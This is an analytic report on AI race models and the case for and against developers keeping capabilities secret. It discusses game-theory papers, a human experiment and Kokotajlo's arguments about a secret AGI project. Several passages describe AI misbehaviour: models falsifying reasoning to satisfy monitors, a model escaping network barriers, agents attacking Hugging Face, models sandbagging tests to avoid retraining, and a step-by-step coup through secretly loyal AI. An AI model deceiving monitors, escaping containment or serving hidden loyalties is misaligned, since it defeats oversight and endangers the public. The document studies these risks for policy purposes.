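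In this race, risk-taking is both more common and more dangerous when information is public. With private information, a team takes risks only if its capability is below 2. The more capable team wins, so the winner takes risks only if both teams are below 2. This happens four times in nine, and the average risk in those cases is 33%. With public information, the leader takes risks whenever its lead is below 1. This happens five times in nine, and the average risk in those cases is 53%.

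The difference grows with μ, because two teams are much less likely both to be weak than to be close together. For two teams, when μ is at least 1 + *e*, the formulas in the paper simplify to

private risk = (1 + e)²/(3μ²)

public risk = e/μ − e²/(3μ²)

At an enmity of 1 and μ = 10, the private risk is only 1.3%, while the public risk is 9.7%.

Public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private information when enmity and μ are both 0.5. Carelessness then matters so much more than capability that even the most capable possible team chooses a safety of only one third if it knows only its own capability. Suppose the two teams' capabilities are 0.45 and 0.05. With private information, the more capable team can't tell how weak its rival is, so it chooses a safety of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk. If it could see its rival's capability, it would choose 0.8 and run a 20% risk. Public knowledge still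 makes close races more dangerous, but here the safety gained when leaders learn they are far ahead outweighs the safety lost when they learn the race is close.

Enmity explains this difference. At μ = 0.5 and an enmity of 1, private and public knowledge carry the same 83% risk. Halving enmity doubles the safety that a leader with a given lead chooses under public information. Under private information, it raises a team's safety by only a third, because a weak team still has little to lose from being careless. At an enmity of 0.5, public knowledge is safer when μ is below about 1.67, and private knowledge is safer above that.

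More competitors usually mean more danger, as Bostrom also argued informally, but private information can reverse this. At an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk under private information from 2.1% to 0.5%, because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. Under public information, the risk rises from 8% to 19%, because some team is more likely to be close behind the leader.

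### Secrecy is not ignorance

A company that hides its progress still knows what it has built, so hiding progress corresponds to private information in the table. In the race with an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, keeping capabilities secret lowers the risk from 42% to 33%, but in the race where both numbers are 0.5, it raises the risk from 67% to 78%. The risk falls to zero in two of the table's three races in the column for no information, but teams in that column don't know even their own capabilities.

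Armstrong and colleagues argued that the no-information case was fairly close to the AI research of their time. In 2013, organisations knew what money and staff they had, but not how hard AI would be or which methods would work. Companies that release a new leading model every few months know much more, though they may still not know how to reach superintelligence. Keeping secrets from competitors cannot bring back the earlier ignorance.

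### When luck plays a part

The model also assumes that the team with the highest score always wins, however small the margin. A leader with a close rival therefore has a strong reason to cut safety, since a tiny cut can turn a certain loss into a certain win. Research seldom works like this, because a weaker team may stumble on the right idea first.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. Two states compete, and a number called decisiveness, *m*, sets how reliably the better performance wins. A state with performance *k*₁ beats one with performance *k*₂ with probability

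e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

Performance is again capability minus safety. The *e* in this formula is the constant 2.718 (rounded), not enmity. If decisiveness is 0, the race is a coin toss. If it is 2, a team with a performance lead of 0.1 wins 55% of the time, and a team with a lead of 0.5 wins 73% of the time. At 6, those chances rise to 65% and 95%. As decisiveness grows without limit, the model approaches the one without luck.

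In an example with an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if decisiveness is above about 6. Below that, hiding capabilities makes the race more dangerous, except that neither state takes any risk when decisiveness is close to 0.

A small element of luck makes public races safer, while private races need a larger one. Public races are most dangerous when two states are nearly tied and each cuts safety for a tiny advantage. Once luck matters, that advantage adds very little to a state's chance of winning. In private races, much of the danger comes from states that know they are weak and suspect they are far behind. A little luck does not change their chances much, so they keep taking risks until luck plays a much larger part.

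Even when decisiveness is very high, public knowledge does little extra harm in this example. With no luck at all, the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49% whether information is private or public. The published example therefore gives good reason to share capabilities in uncertain races, and almost no reason to hide them in races without luck. With a larger μ, public knowledge would do more harm in a race without luck.

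Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states will think a race is decisive when they expect quick, predictable progress, and they give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942, the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb, and it spent heavily on the project. If AI developers can now predict how much their models will improve with more computing power, their race has become more decisive than it was in 2023. But several companies have stayed close together and kept selling their models, so being a month behind has not yet meant losing.

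A state that loses the race can also cause a disaster by running dangerous tests along the way, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety depend partly on the loser. If the winner counts for 70% and chooses a safety of 0.8, while the loser chooses 0.3, overall safety is 0.65 and the risk is 35%, rather than the 20% it would be if only the winner mattered. States also become less careful, because each suffers less from its own carelessness. In the example without luck or information, the risk is 20% if only the winner matters, but 56% if both states matter equally. The loser's influence also raises the risk when information is private or public. Some weak states become more careful, since their choices now matter even if they lose, but not enough to offset this increase.

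### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War races. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He wanted the Americans to think they were too far behind to compete. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. If the Americans had known the real numbers, they would have had less reason to hurry.

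The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 shows the opposite danger. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme a low priority, partly because his government underestimated Soviet progress. Once the launch made the Soviet success public, the Americans hurried. Their first attempt failed in December, and they put up a satellite in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without setting off a race with its rivals.

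These cases are plausible illustrations of the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to fit its four combinations of public or private knowledge and large or small gaps. They also mostly show how fast states built things, whereas the model is about how many precautions they dropped. The missile race is still a useful warning about partial secrecy. The Soviets hid their real capability while advertising a false one, and rivals who can't check a boast may have to assume it is true.

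### Rivals who can answer each other

In all these models, teams choose their level of safety only once, so a company can learn that its rival is close behind but can't respond if the rival slows down. Anthropic and Google DeepMind, however, can watch each other for years. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. Whether companies can sustain such restraint without an enforceable agreement depends largely on what they can see of each other's work.

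*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continuously choose how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a steady speed, slower than a company developing AI at full speed. There is no danger unless the best AI gets ahead of safety research. If it does, a disaster may happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

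If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, they can keep pace with safety research out of self-interest alone. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can sustain itself, and restraint may depend on each company knowing that if it speeds up, the other will too. This threat works only if the other company notices, so Fudenberg and Koh also suppose that a company sees its rival's new model only when it comes out, after a fixed delay. A company can then cheat by racing unseen during the delay. By the time its rival responds, the company has a lead that the rival can't close, because both are now going at top speed.

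A worked example gives a sense of how much the delay matters. Suppose that safety research advances half as fast as a company can race. A year of racing raises a company's own profits by about 80% and lowers its rival's by about 40%, and both companies discount future profits by about 10% a year. These figures are invented, and the danger is the same however far AI has outrun safety. The formulas then give the longest delay at which the threat still keeps both companies in check:

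| Rate of disaster per year once AI outruns safety | Longest delay at which restraint can last |
|---|---|
| 2% | None |
| 3% | 3 months |
| 5% | 13 months |
| 10% | 3 years |
| 30% or more | Any delay |

The general result holds for other figures, though the delays would differ. In this model, longer secrecy never makes restraint easier, and at middling levels of danger it can make restraint impossible. This is relevant to models that companies keep in-house. If Anthropic had not told the public about Model 2, its competitors might never have learned how capable it was. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress early, for example by letting outside evaluators work inside them. Openness doesn't guarantee restraint, however, because racing is also an equilibrium at every delay.

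*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, is less encouraging about quick detection. In its model, each company can stop for good, but its rival finds out only after a random delay. A company that hears nothing can't tell whether its rival is still racing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived yet. If news travels slowly enough, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. If it travels fast enough, every equilibrium ends with both stopping, after an overshoot that is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

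But each company would rather stop second, and it loses less by waiting if it can quickly learn what its rival has done. This matters when companies suspect that a rival might never stop, whatever happens. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and still faster detection can restore it. A small increase in openness may therefore be worse than no increase, even if a large one would be better.

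These models reach a different conclusion from the 2013 model partly because they are about a different kind of knowledge. A company has a reason to hurry if it learns that its rival is one month behind, but a reason to pause if it learns that its rival has paused training. Secrecy about progress usually hides both facts.

### Learning by copying

Companies may copy whatever seems to succeed rather than work out an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of developers who do this. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe developers work faster but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings.

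Suppose unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and the prize for finishing is far larger than the earnings along the way. If the risk of a setback is below 33%, developers do better on average when everyone is unsafe. If it is above 78%, developers who copy successful rivals end up behaving safely. Between those figures, everyone would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe developers keep winning, so others copy them. In longer races, where earnings along the way matter more than the prize, unsafe behaviour becomes rare if others are likely enough to discover it. A developer who is caught earns nothing in that round, and hiding one's conduct removes this deterrent.

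### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

Each player ran a company that competed with one other. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more points. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, and tied players split the prize. A winner or tied player who had ever chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending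 on the group.

Even in the riskiest group, a single unsafe move was tempting. Two players who are safe for nine rounds earn 59 points each, counting half the prize. If one of them is unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and has about 110 points, with a 10% chance of losing them. But the other player can see the move and respond with an unsafe one.

The results supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players whose maximum risk was 90% were unsafe about as often as those whose maximum was 60%, and a player's general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The group with a maximum of 10%, which the researchers added later, was unsafe more often than the other two.

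In analyses the researchers had not planned, players were more likely to act unsafely if their rival had just done so. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. In the version the researchers had registered in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Fear of falling behind may well drive people to take risks, but this experiment gives only modest support for that idea, less than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, a player who was behind was more likely to turn unsafe than one who was ahead. But the difference was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just been unsafe, the pattern seemed to disappear or reverse.

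The experiment can't show whether secrecy makes races safer, because every player could see the rival's progress, moves and accumulated risk. If players do copy one another, hiding moves could make a race safer by stopping one unsafe move from provoking another, or more dangerous by stopping a safe move from reassuring the rival. A version in which half the pairs could not see each other's moves would test this directly. The race in the experiment was also much milder than a real one, since a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

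*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models playing the game follow more extreme policies than people do, so the human results may be a poor guide if companies let AI agents make such choices.

### What the models leave out

In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own. For the argument about secrecy, the most serious flaw in the models is that the teams are nearly all alike. In the 2013 model, every team has the same enmity and the same wish to avoid a disaster. The case for secrecy is that it keeps careless teams behind careful ones, and that can't be tested with a model that has no careless teams.

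Emery-Xu and colleagues model a race in which some states mind a disaster less than others, and suggest that autocracies might mind less than democracies. In their model, even a state that minds a great deal cuts its safety when it races against one that doesn't. But the model treats a state's ability as unrelated to its carelessness, and publishing a method doesn't make any state more capable, so it can't show whether secrecy holds the right teams back.

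The models also leave out espionage. They assume either that everyone knows the capabilities or that nobody knows a rival's, whereas a successful spy gives one side knowledge that the other lacks. Stealing an AI model's weights also changes the thief's capabilities, which a formal model can't represent if it fixes each team's capability at the start. After seeing such thefts in their strategy games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider them one of the most likely triggers of open war late in a race.

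Agreements matter because hiding progress may increase enmity. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust, but they treat enmity as fixed in their model. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 2, the risk is 19% if two teams hide their capabilities and 23% if they reveal them, so secrecy looks slightly better. But if hiding makes the teams suspicious enough to raise enmity to 1, the risk rises to 33%. Secrecy would lose its advantage once it raised enmity to about 0.66.

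Most of the models also have no government that could change the rules. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that a catastrophe that hurts everyone equally cancels out when each company decides whether to go first, so a developer may ignore even a very large shared danger. A government could make whoever causes a disaster liable for it, or require the winner to share its profits. Sharing profits works like lowering enmity, because losing would be less bad. Liability is harder to enforce, because nobody may be left to sue after an extreme disaster, but the paper argues that it could still deter companies beforehand.

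Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, do include policy. In their model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the same resources among more companies raises the risk. They find that mergers, limits on resources and a cautious public project can each help in some circumstances. But governments may also be competitors. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two countries racing to superintelligence. It lists each country's uncertainty about how far ahead or behind it is as something for future work to add.

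The 2013 model has no government, which also limits the claim that knowing about rivals is dangerous. In the model, only a team's competitors can learn about its capability, and they can respond only by adjusting their own level of safety. A regulator who learned that two companies were nearly tied could order both to slow down.

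## The case against secrecy: unchecked power and undetected failures

A regulator can order two companies to slow down only if it knows how far each has got, and the people who know may prefer not to say. Daniel Kokotajlo starts from this problem in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). By AGI he means an AI system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task, which is a stricter standard than Aguirre's. He argues that:

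1. The leaders of a project that builds AGI will want to hide it.
2. A few dozen people will then have to judge whether it is safe.
3. They will probably miss the failures that matter most.
4. If the system does obey them, the same few people will hold unprecedented power.

Kokotajlo therefore expects secrecy to go badly whether or not alignment works, because too few people would be looking for signs of disobedience, and an obedient system would take its orders from too small a group.

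### Why leaders would hide their strongest systems

Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that companies usually announced a new frontier capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer because they would fear a public backlash, competitors racing harder to catch up, and enemies at home or abroad who might get the project shut down.

The leaders of a secret AI project would probably tell the White House about it out of self-interest. A president who first learned of the project from an employee might shut it down, while one who already knew might consider the employee a traitor. A few officials would then know about the project, but legislators and most outside scientists would not, because each additional person told could leak it.

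Kokotajlo cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent and says it was hidden from Congress partly for fear of losing its funding. In 1944 Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few congressional leaders about the bomb to keep the money coming, but most members kept voting for the funds without knowing what they were for. Harry Truman, who had led a Senate inquiry into war spending, got his first full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. Soviet spies had sent home thousands of pages by then, so the project was much better hidden from the people meant to supervise it than from a foreign rival.

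The comparison with the Manhattan Project fails in some ways that should reassure people. Congress didn't know that the bomb project existed, whereas any legislator today can name the companies building the strongest AI and see their data centres from the road, though legislators don't know how capable the newest systems are. Unlike AI companies, the Manhattan Project had no customers or private investors to impress, and the country was at war. But the comparison is also too comforting in one respect, because an AI system, unlike a bomb, could hide its faults from the people who build it.

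Employees of AI companies also leak information, and some have described unreleased models to Axios. Google's censored search engine for China and its work on drone footage for the Pentagon both became public in 2018, and employees protested against them. But Kokotajlo points out that an AGI project would need fewer people than those did. AI workers don't talk to journalists, and their owner can read everything they write and erase their memories. Leaks will provide less protection as companies automate their research. Kokotajlo would be wrong about this if training AGI required live learning from millions of customers, since nobody could do that in secret.

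### The gap in late 2026

The dates of Anthropic's unreleased models allow a rough check of Kokotajlo's guess. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the company finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic described Model 2 publicly on 14 August, and the evaluator METR mentioned the other two in a report on 5 November. The public heard of each model within about three months of the end of its training, which is at or below the bottom of Kokotajlo's range.

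Customers waited longer. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November. If they are as good as Model 2, customers waited between three and four months for a model of that quality. If they are weaker, customers are still waiting. For OpenAI, the only evidence comes from the insiders who spoke to Axios.

A gap of the same length now covers more progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, so four months in late 2026 brought roughly as much progress as eight months at the pace of early 2025, when Kokotajlo made his guess. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive as working without AI, double what staff had estimated for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These are informal self-reports, and people judge their own productivity badly, but the public had no access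 to the model.

The gap can also mislead people about the trend. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who observed that the acceleration is visible only if unreleased models are counted. Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that progress had continued at its old pace, apart from one jump. A legislature that judged AI by the products on sale would make that mistake.

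### Keeping models in-house for safety

Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI want the companies to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, mainly for safety rather than secrecy. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes the debate over this proposal. Customers might still benefit through narrower products for business, science or mathematics. Some insiders think researchers can solve the safety problems, while others want to stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

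Keeping a model in-house would stop customers from using it to build weapons or break into banks, and stop rivals from copying it through its answers. It would do much less about a model that misbehaves on its own. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on unreleased models, so a ban on release would not have prevented the attack. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company's responsibility "starts in training" and covers its own use of models. OpenAI now addresses the danger from unreleased models by requiring its developers to cut frontier training off from the internet and to assess risks at several stages of development.

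A ban on release would also remove a source of information. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it drew partly on what it had learned from the public version of the company's model Opus 4.6. Academics, customers and competitors also test released models, in ways the developer may not have thought of. A company could make up for some of this loss by inviting outsiders to study its internal models and publishing what they find. Otherwise, a policy that its staff supported for safety reasons would produce the situation Kokotajlo warns about.

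### What a few people can miss

The people inside a secret project would have to answer questions that nobody has settled before, such as whether the system should refuse orders if the company's leaders become corrupt, who may use it to plan a lawsuit or an election campaign, and who reads the records afterwards. They might also have to decide whether to redesign the system so that researchers could read its thoughts, even if this took months and made the system weaker. Kokotajlo expects a few tired executives and officials to make these decisions on the basis of speculation, and to prefer answers that let the work continue.

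Kokotajlo also separates alignment failures by whether the system tries to hide them. A model that refuses harmless requests will keep refusing them until somebody fixes it. But a model with a goal its makers didn't intend may behave well in tests to avoid being retrained. He expects hurried and largely automated development to produce at least a few failures of this second kind. Once AI systems have wide access and responsibility, one hidden failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

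He compares AI with rockets. SpaceX's engineers can simulate a launch using well-understood laws of physics, yet their new rockets still blow up, and the engineers learn from each explosion. AI researchers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a training run will produce. They also can't reliably measure those goals afterwards, so a model could hide its goals without any visible failure for them to learn from.

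Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes leave out their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy the monitors. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If so, giving more researchers access might not help, since a thousand of them could run the same tests and get the same reassuring results. Kokotajlo thinks openness could bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. Those numbers are guesses, and the gain would depend on whether outsiders tried things that insiders had not.

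METR's reviews are some evidence that they do. In February, Anthropic's tests of how well its models could work alone had mostly become too easy to be useful. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the company therefore judged the risk mainly from a survey of 16 employees, fewer than the few dozen Kokotajlo feared. METR (2026) objected to the sample size and the wording of the questions, and judged in May that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion.

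The company's August report got a better verdict. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. It told METR that its best estimate of the speedup was just under a factor of two and more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. The two statements are consistent, but the public one was more reassuring.

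Companies have also disclosed lapses that outsiders could hardly have discovered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop the company's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. Whether staff overlooked this or knew and thought it harmless, the public learned of it from the August risk report, four months after the lapse ended. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other lapses from the same report, including agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

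OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke through the barriers meant to keep it off the network. It disclosed the pause on 18 November, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). The decision to pause speaks well of the people who made it. But for seven weeks after training resumed, nobody outside the company could ask whether twelve days had been long enough.

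Both companies published embarrassing facts about themselves, unlike the secret project that Kokotajlo describes. But they chose when to publish and how much, and a company that wanted to hide a lapse would presumably have left it out.

### Three ways AI could help a small group seize power

Kokotajlo's last claim is about AI that works as intended. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a few people could use such systems to take over a state, including an established democracy. Citizens can also lose their leverage over a government gradually, without anyone intending it, whereas somebody has to plan a coup.

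Ordinary coups need many helpers. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how they succeed. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so they side with whoever they think will win. Plotters occupy a radio station and a few important buildings and announce that the army is with them. If nobody contradicts them, even soldiers who hate the plot give way, because each thinks the others have accepted it. A tenth of an army can win this way. But some soldiers must first agree to take part, and soldiers in established democracies expect one another to refuse.

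AI could make those soldiers unnecessary. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three risk factors, which depend on secrecy to different degrees.

AI systems may replace officials, engineers or soldiers and obey a single leader. This needs no secrecy, since a president could argue publicly that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, just as existing weapons do whatever their operators tell them. The American Constitution does not address robot armies, so Davidson isn't confident that courts would find this illegal. Even if opponents knew exactly what was happening, they would still have to stop it.

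**Hidden loyalties.** An AI system may seem to serve an army or a ministry while working for someone else. This depends entirely on secrecy, because whoever built in the loyalty would have to hide it from colleagues, auditors and customers for as long as anyone kept a copy of the model. Davidson imagines someone inventing a new test five years later and trying it on the old weights. To find a hidden loyalty, auditors may need access to the model's inner workings, training data and training code, which companies have the strongest commercial reasons to protect.

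A few people may control AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. Secrecy makes this advantage more dangerous because nobody prepares for an attack they don't know is possible. Davidson and colleagues noted in April 2025 that companies had no duty to tell the public how capable their internal models were. Leaders could also instruct a loyal model to do badly on tests so that inspectors would underestimate it.

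The risk factors also strengthen one another. Today, building a hidden loyalty into a leading model would take a lot of technical work, and many people could notice it. A chief executive whose engineers were AI systems that obeyed every instruction could have them do it without telling another person.

### A coup step by step

Suppose AI systems have taken over most of the research at the leading AI company, and the chief executive has insisted that they follow any instruction that isn't plainly illegal. He asks them to make the next model secretly loyal to him and to train it to pass the company's safety tests. The few remaining human engineers see good test results. The new model helps build its successor and passes on the loyalty.

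Because the company's AI is the best available, the army uses it to design drones and the software that commands them. A few years later, the government tries to break up the company. A tenth of the drones surround the ministries and broadcasting stations, while the rest receive conflicting orders and do nothing. Davidson thinks a loyal tenth would be enough if the other systems stayed out of a constitutional crisis.

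Secrecy has to hold throughout those years. It would fail if one engineer read the instructions given to the AI researchers, or if an outside auditor with full access looked at the training data. The plot could also fail if the army had bought a second company's system with the power to shut the first one down. Davidson adds that any army would run on hundreds of specialised systems, and that reviewers already looking for foreign sabotage might notice the flaw.

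Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, hoped another difficulty would deter executives. Anyone who can build an AI that deceives everybody else has to wonder whether it is also deceiving its builder. Davidson wasn't convinced, because he thought the company could train the model to beat outsiders' tests, keep its own better tests out of the training, and trust the model if it passed those.

Filan also asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States. Davidson said 10%, about the same as his figure for a takeover by AI systems themselves, but called the number "very made up". To explain it, he imagined two necessary steps, each with a 40% chance, which multiply to 16%. He then wondered whether his figure should be higher, because a president and a company are separate routes to a coup. He gave no timeframe.

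The estimate is too rough to show how much of the danger comes from secrecy. If companies hid nothing, seizing power through a company would be much harder, but a president could still openly demand loyal robots. Disclosure helps most where courts, legislators and voters can still act on it. Davidson thinks countries that are already fairly autocratic, such as China and Russia, are at very large risk, since their leaders have little need to hide their actions.

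### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to share Bostrom's worry that openness would intensify the race, and thought the winner would be somebody who neglected safety or used AI to take power from others.

He now thinks much of this race is happening anyway. He no longer expects an announcement to make rivals speed up, because he believes they are already going about as fast as they can. He also expects the Chinese government to find out what American companies have built, whether or not the American public does.

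He also decided that his idea of openness had been too simple, because it considered only publishing a model's weights and code or telling almost nobody about it. A middle course could let the public know what the newest systems can do and let scientists study them, without terrorists getting the weights.

His views changed most on power. He had assumed that the way to stop bad people from seizing power with AGI was for good people to build it first. He now expects events to be chaotic enough to tempt good people to seize power too. Suppose a project's leaders took reckless risks in secret, and everything turned out fine. They might face trial for those risks if they gave up power, and they could ask their AGI, an extremely capable adviser that follows their instructions, how to stay out of prison.

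Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in all this, and events in 2026 cast doubt on the claim that rivals are already moving as fast as they can. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed models, and when Amodei called for a voluntary slowdown in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. If companies can slow down, they also have room to speed up, so news of a rival's breakthrough could still change their pace, for better or worse.

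### Does disclosure help the wrong people?

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing exactly what was speeding up the research could give others a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks that METR was worried about.

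Kokotajlo accepts that openness lets some bad actors learn things sooner, but he thinks people exaggerate the harm and that a project's leaders have a motive to do so. Much of what he wants published would do little to help a rival. A company's argument for why its model is safe, for example, doesn't explain how to build the model. He also thinks China's spies would already have most of the rest.

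That reply works better for China than for a smaller American company or a developer of open-weight models, which may have no spies and may learn a great deal from hearing that a method works. The official American account of the bomb project helped Soviet engineers in this way. McCandlish's worry is therefore reasonable for the methods behind the speed-up, but it doesn't apply to the speed-up itself, which METR published, or to the filters that didn't run. Readers still have to take METR's word for conclusions whose evidence they can't see.

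### Might a secret project behave better than an open race?

The most attractive argument for secrecy is that a single project with a long lead would have time for safety work, and only a few people would be able to misuse its models.

Davidson partly agrees. He thinks the present arrangement is so poor that one carefully designed government project could lower the risk of a coup, but he would prefer several regulated companies. Two companies that trained their models separately could check each other's models for hidden loyalties, and an army could let one company's system run a robot and give the other's the power to switch it off. A lone project would have to inspect itself, because nobody else would have good enough AI.

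Davidson's design also includes checks and balances, which work only if people outside the project know what it is doing. A country can put all its best AI research in one place and still require the project to answer to a legislature, but secrecy removes this safeguard. Leaders without competitors have time to be careful, but they may not use it that way, and under secrecy no outsider would know whether they had.

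Kokotajlo concedes that even with more openness, the same few people would still make the decisions. He hopes only that more voices would inform the discussion and that a seizure of power would be harder if the rest of society could see it coming.

### Could publicity lead to bad policy?

Voters and politicians who learn that a company has a frighteningly capable model may respond foolishly. They might ban useful research, hand the technology to a president who wants it for himself, or even insist on faster development, as Americans did after the launch of Sputnik.

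IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar and Senator Brian Schatz reacting to Axios' November report. Casar wanted the public to hear directly from the employees, and Schatz thought it indefensible to wait until the next year to act. A progressive activist told the companies to "Pull the plug." Most of these few demands were for oversight, which is much easier to call for than to write into a good law.

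These people were also reacting to anonymous accounts of models they could not examine. Nobody in Congress could tell whether the insiders were describing a few bad test runs or a general loss of control. Politicians argued about the subject despite the secrecy, but with worse information than the companies had. Official disclosure would at least have given them dates, test results and someone to question.

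Kokotajlo's main reply to the fear of bad policy is that secrecy is worse. A legislature can repeal a clumsy law, but a hidden failure in a system more capable than its makers may be impossible to correct. This reply is weaker if publicity leads a government to take over the leading project, which would also be hard to reverse and would give a president the loyal systems that Davidson worries about. It also matters who is told, because if the White House learns what a company has built and Congress doesn't, the president can take control of it with nobody else in a position to object.

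## Informing overseers without informing rivals

A company can share a secret with its overseers without revealing it to competitors. A drug maker applying to sell a new medicine shows the regulator exactly how it makes the drug, while competitors see the trial results but not the manufacturing process. AI developers could similarly hide their methods from rivals and thieves while showing the people who hold them to account enough to judge what they are doing.

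The table gives one workable arrangement. The public and rivals share a column because a company can't tell one without telling the other.

| What a developer could disclose | Public, and so rivals | Regulators | Outside evaluators | Staff | Would publishing it help a careless team catch up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | Use of the model, no copy | Use of the model, no copy | The few who need them | Yes, at once |
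| Algorithms and training methods | No | On the company's premises | On the premises, where a safety question depends on them | Those who work on them | Yes, especially a team that has chips but lacks ideas |
| Capability results | Yes, without dangerous details | In full | In full | In full | A little, by showing what is possible |
| Safety cases | Yes, without details useful to attackers | In full | In full | In full | Hardly |
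| Incidents | Yes, once the company has fixed the weakness | Within days | With the logs | In full | Hardly |
| Who may give the AI orders | Yes | With records of the orders | With records of the orders | Yes | No |

Capability results are riskier to publish than safety cases or incidents, because news of a strong model can make rivals race harder.

Training methods are the difficult case, because rivals want them and an inspector looking for a hidden loyalty in an AI may need them just as much. Inspectors could examine the methods on the company's premises and take away only their own conclusions.

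Staff need to know who may give the AI orders because leaders can hide things from them too, as in Davidson's coup scenario.

### What developers could publish

Kokotajlo, who argues against developing AGI in secret, and Dean Ball disagree about much of AI policy, but in 2024 they published a joint list of proposals in Time magazine. They wanted companies to tell the public about a major new capability when they first observe it, not when they start selling it. They also asked for whistleblower protections and for companies to publish safety cases and the goals and rules they train their models to follow.

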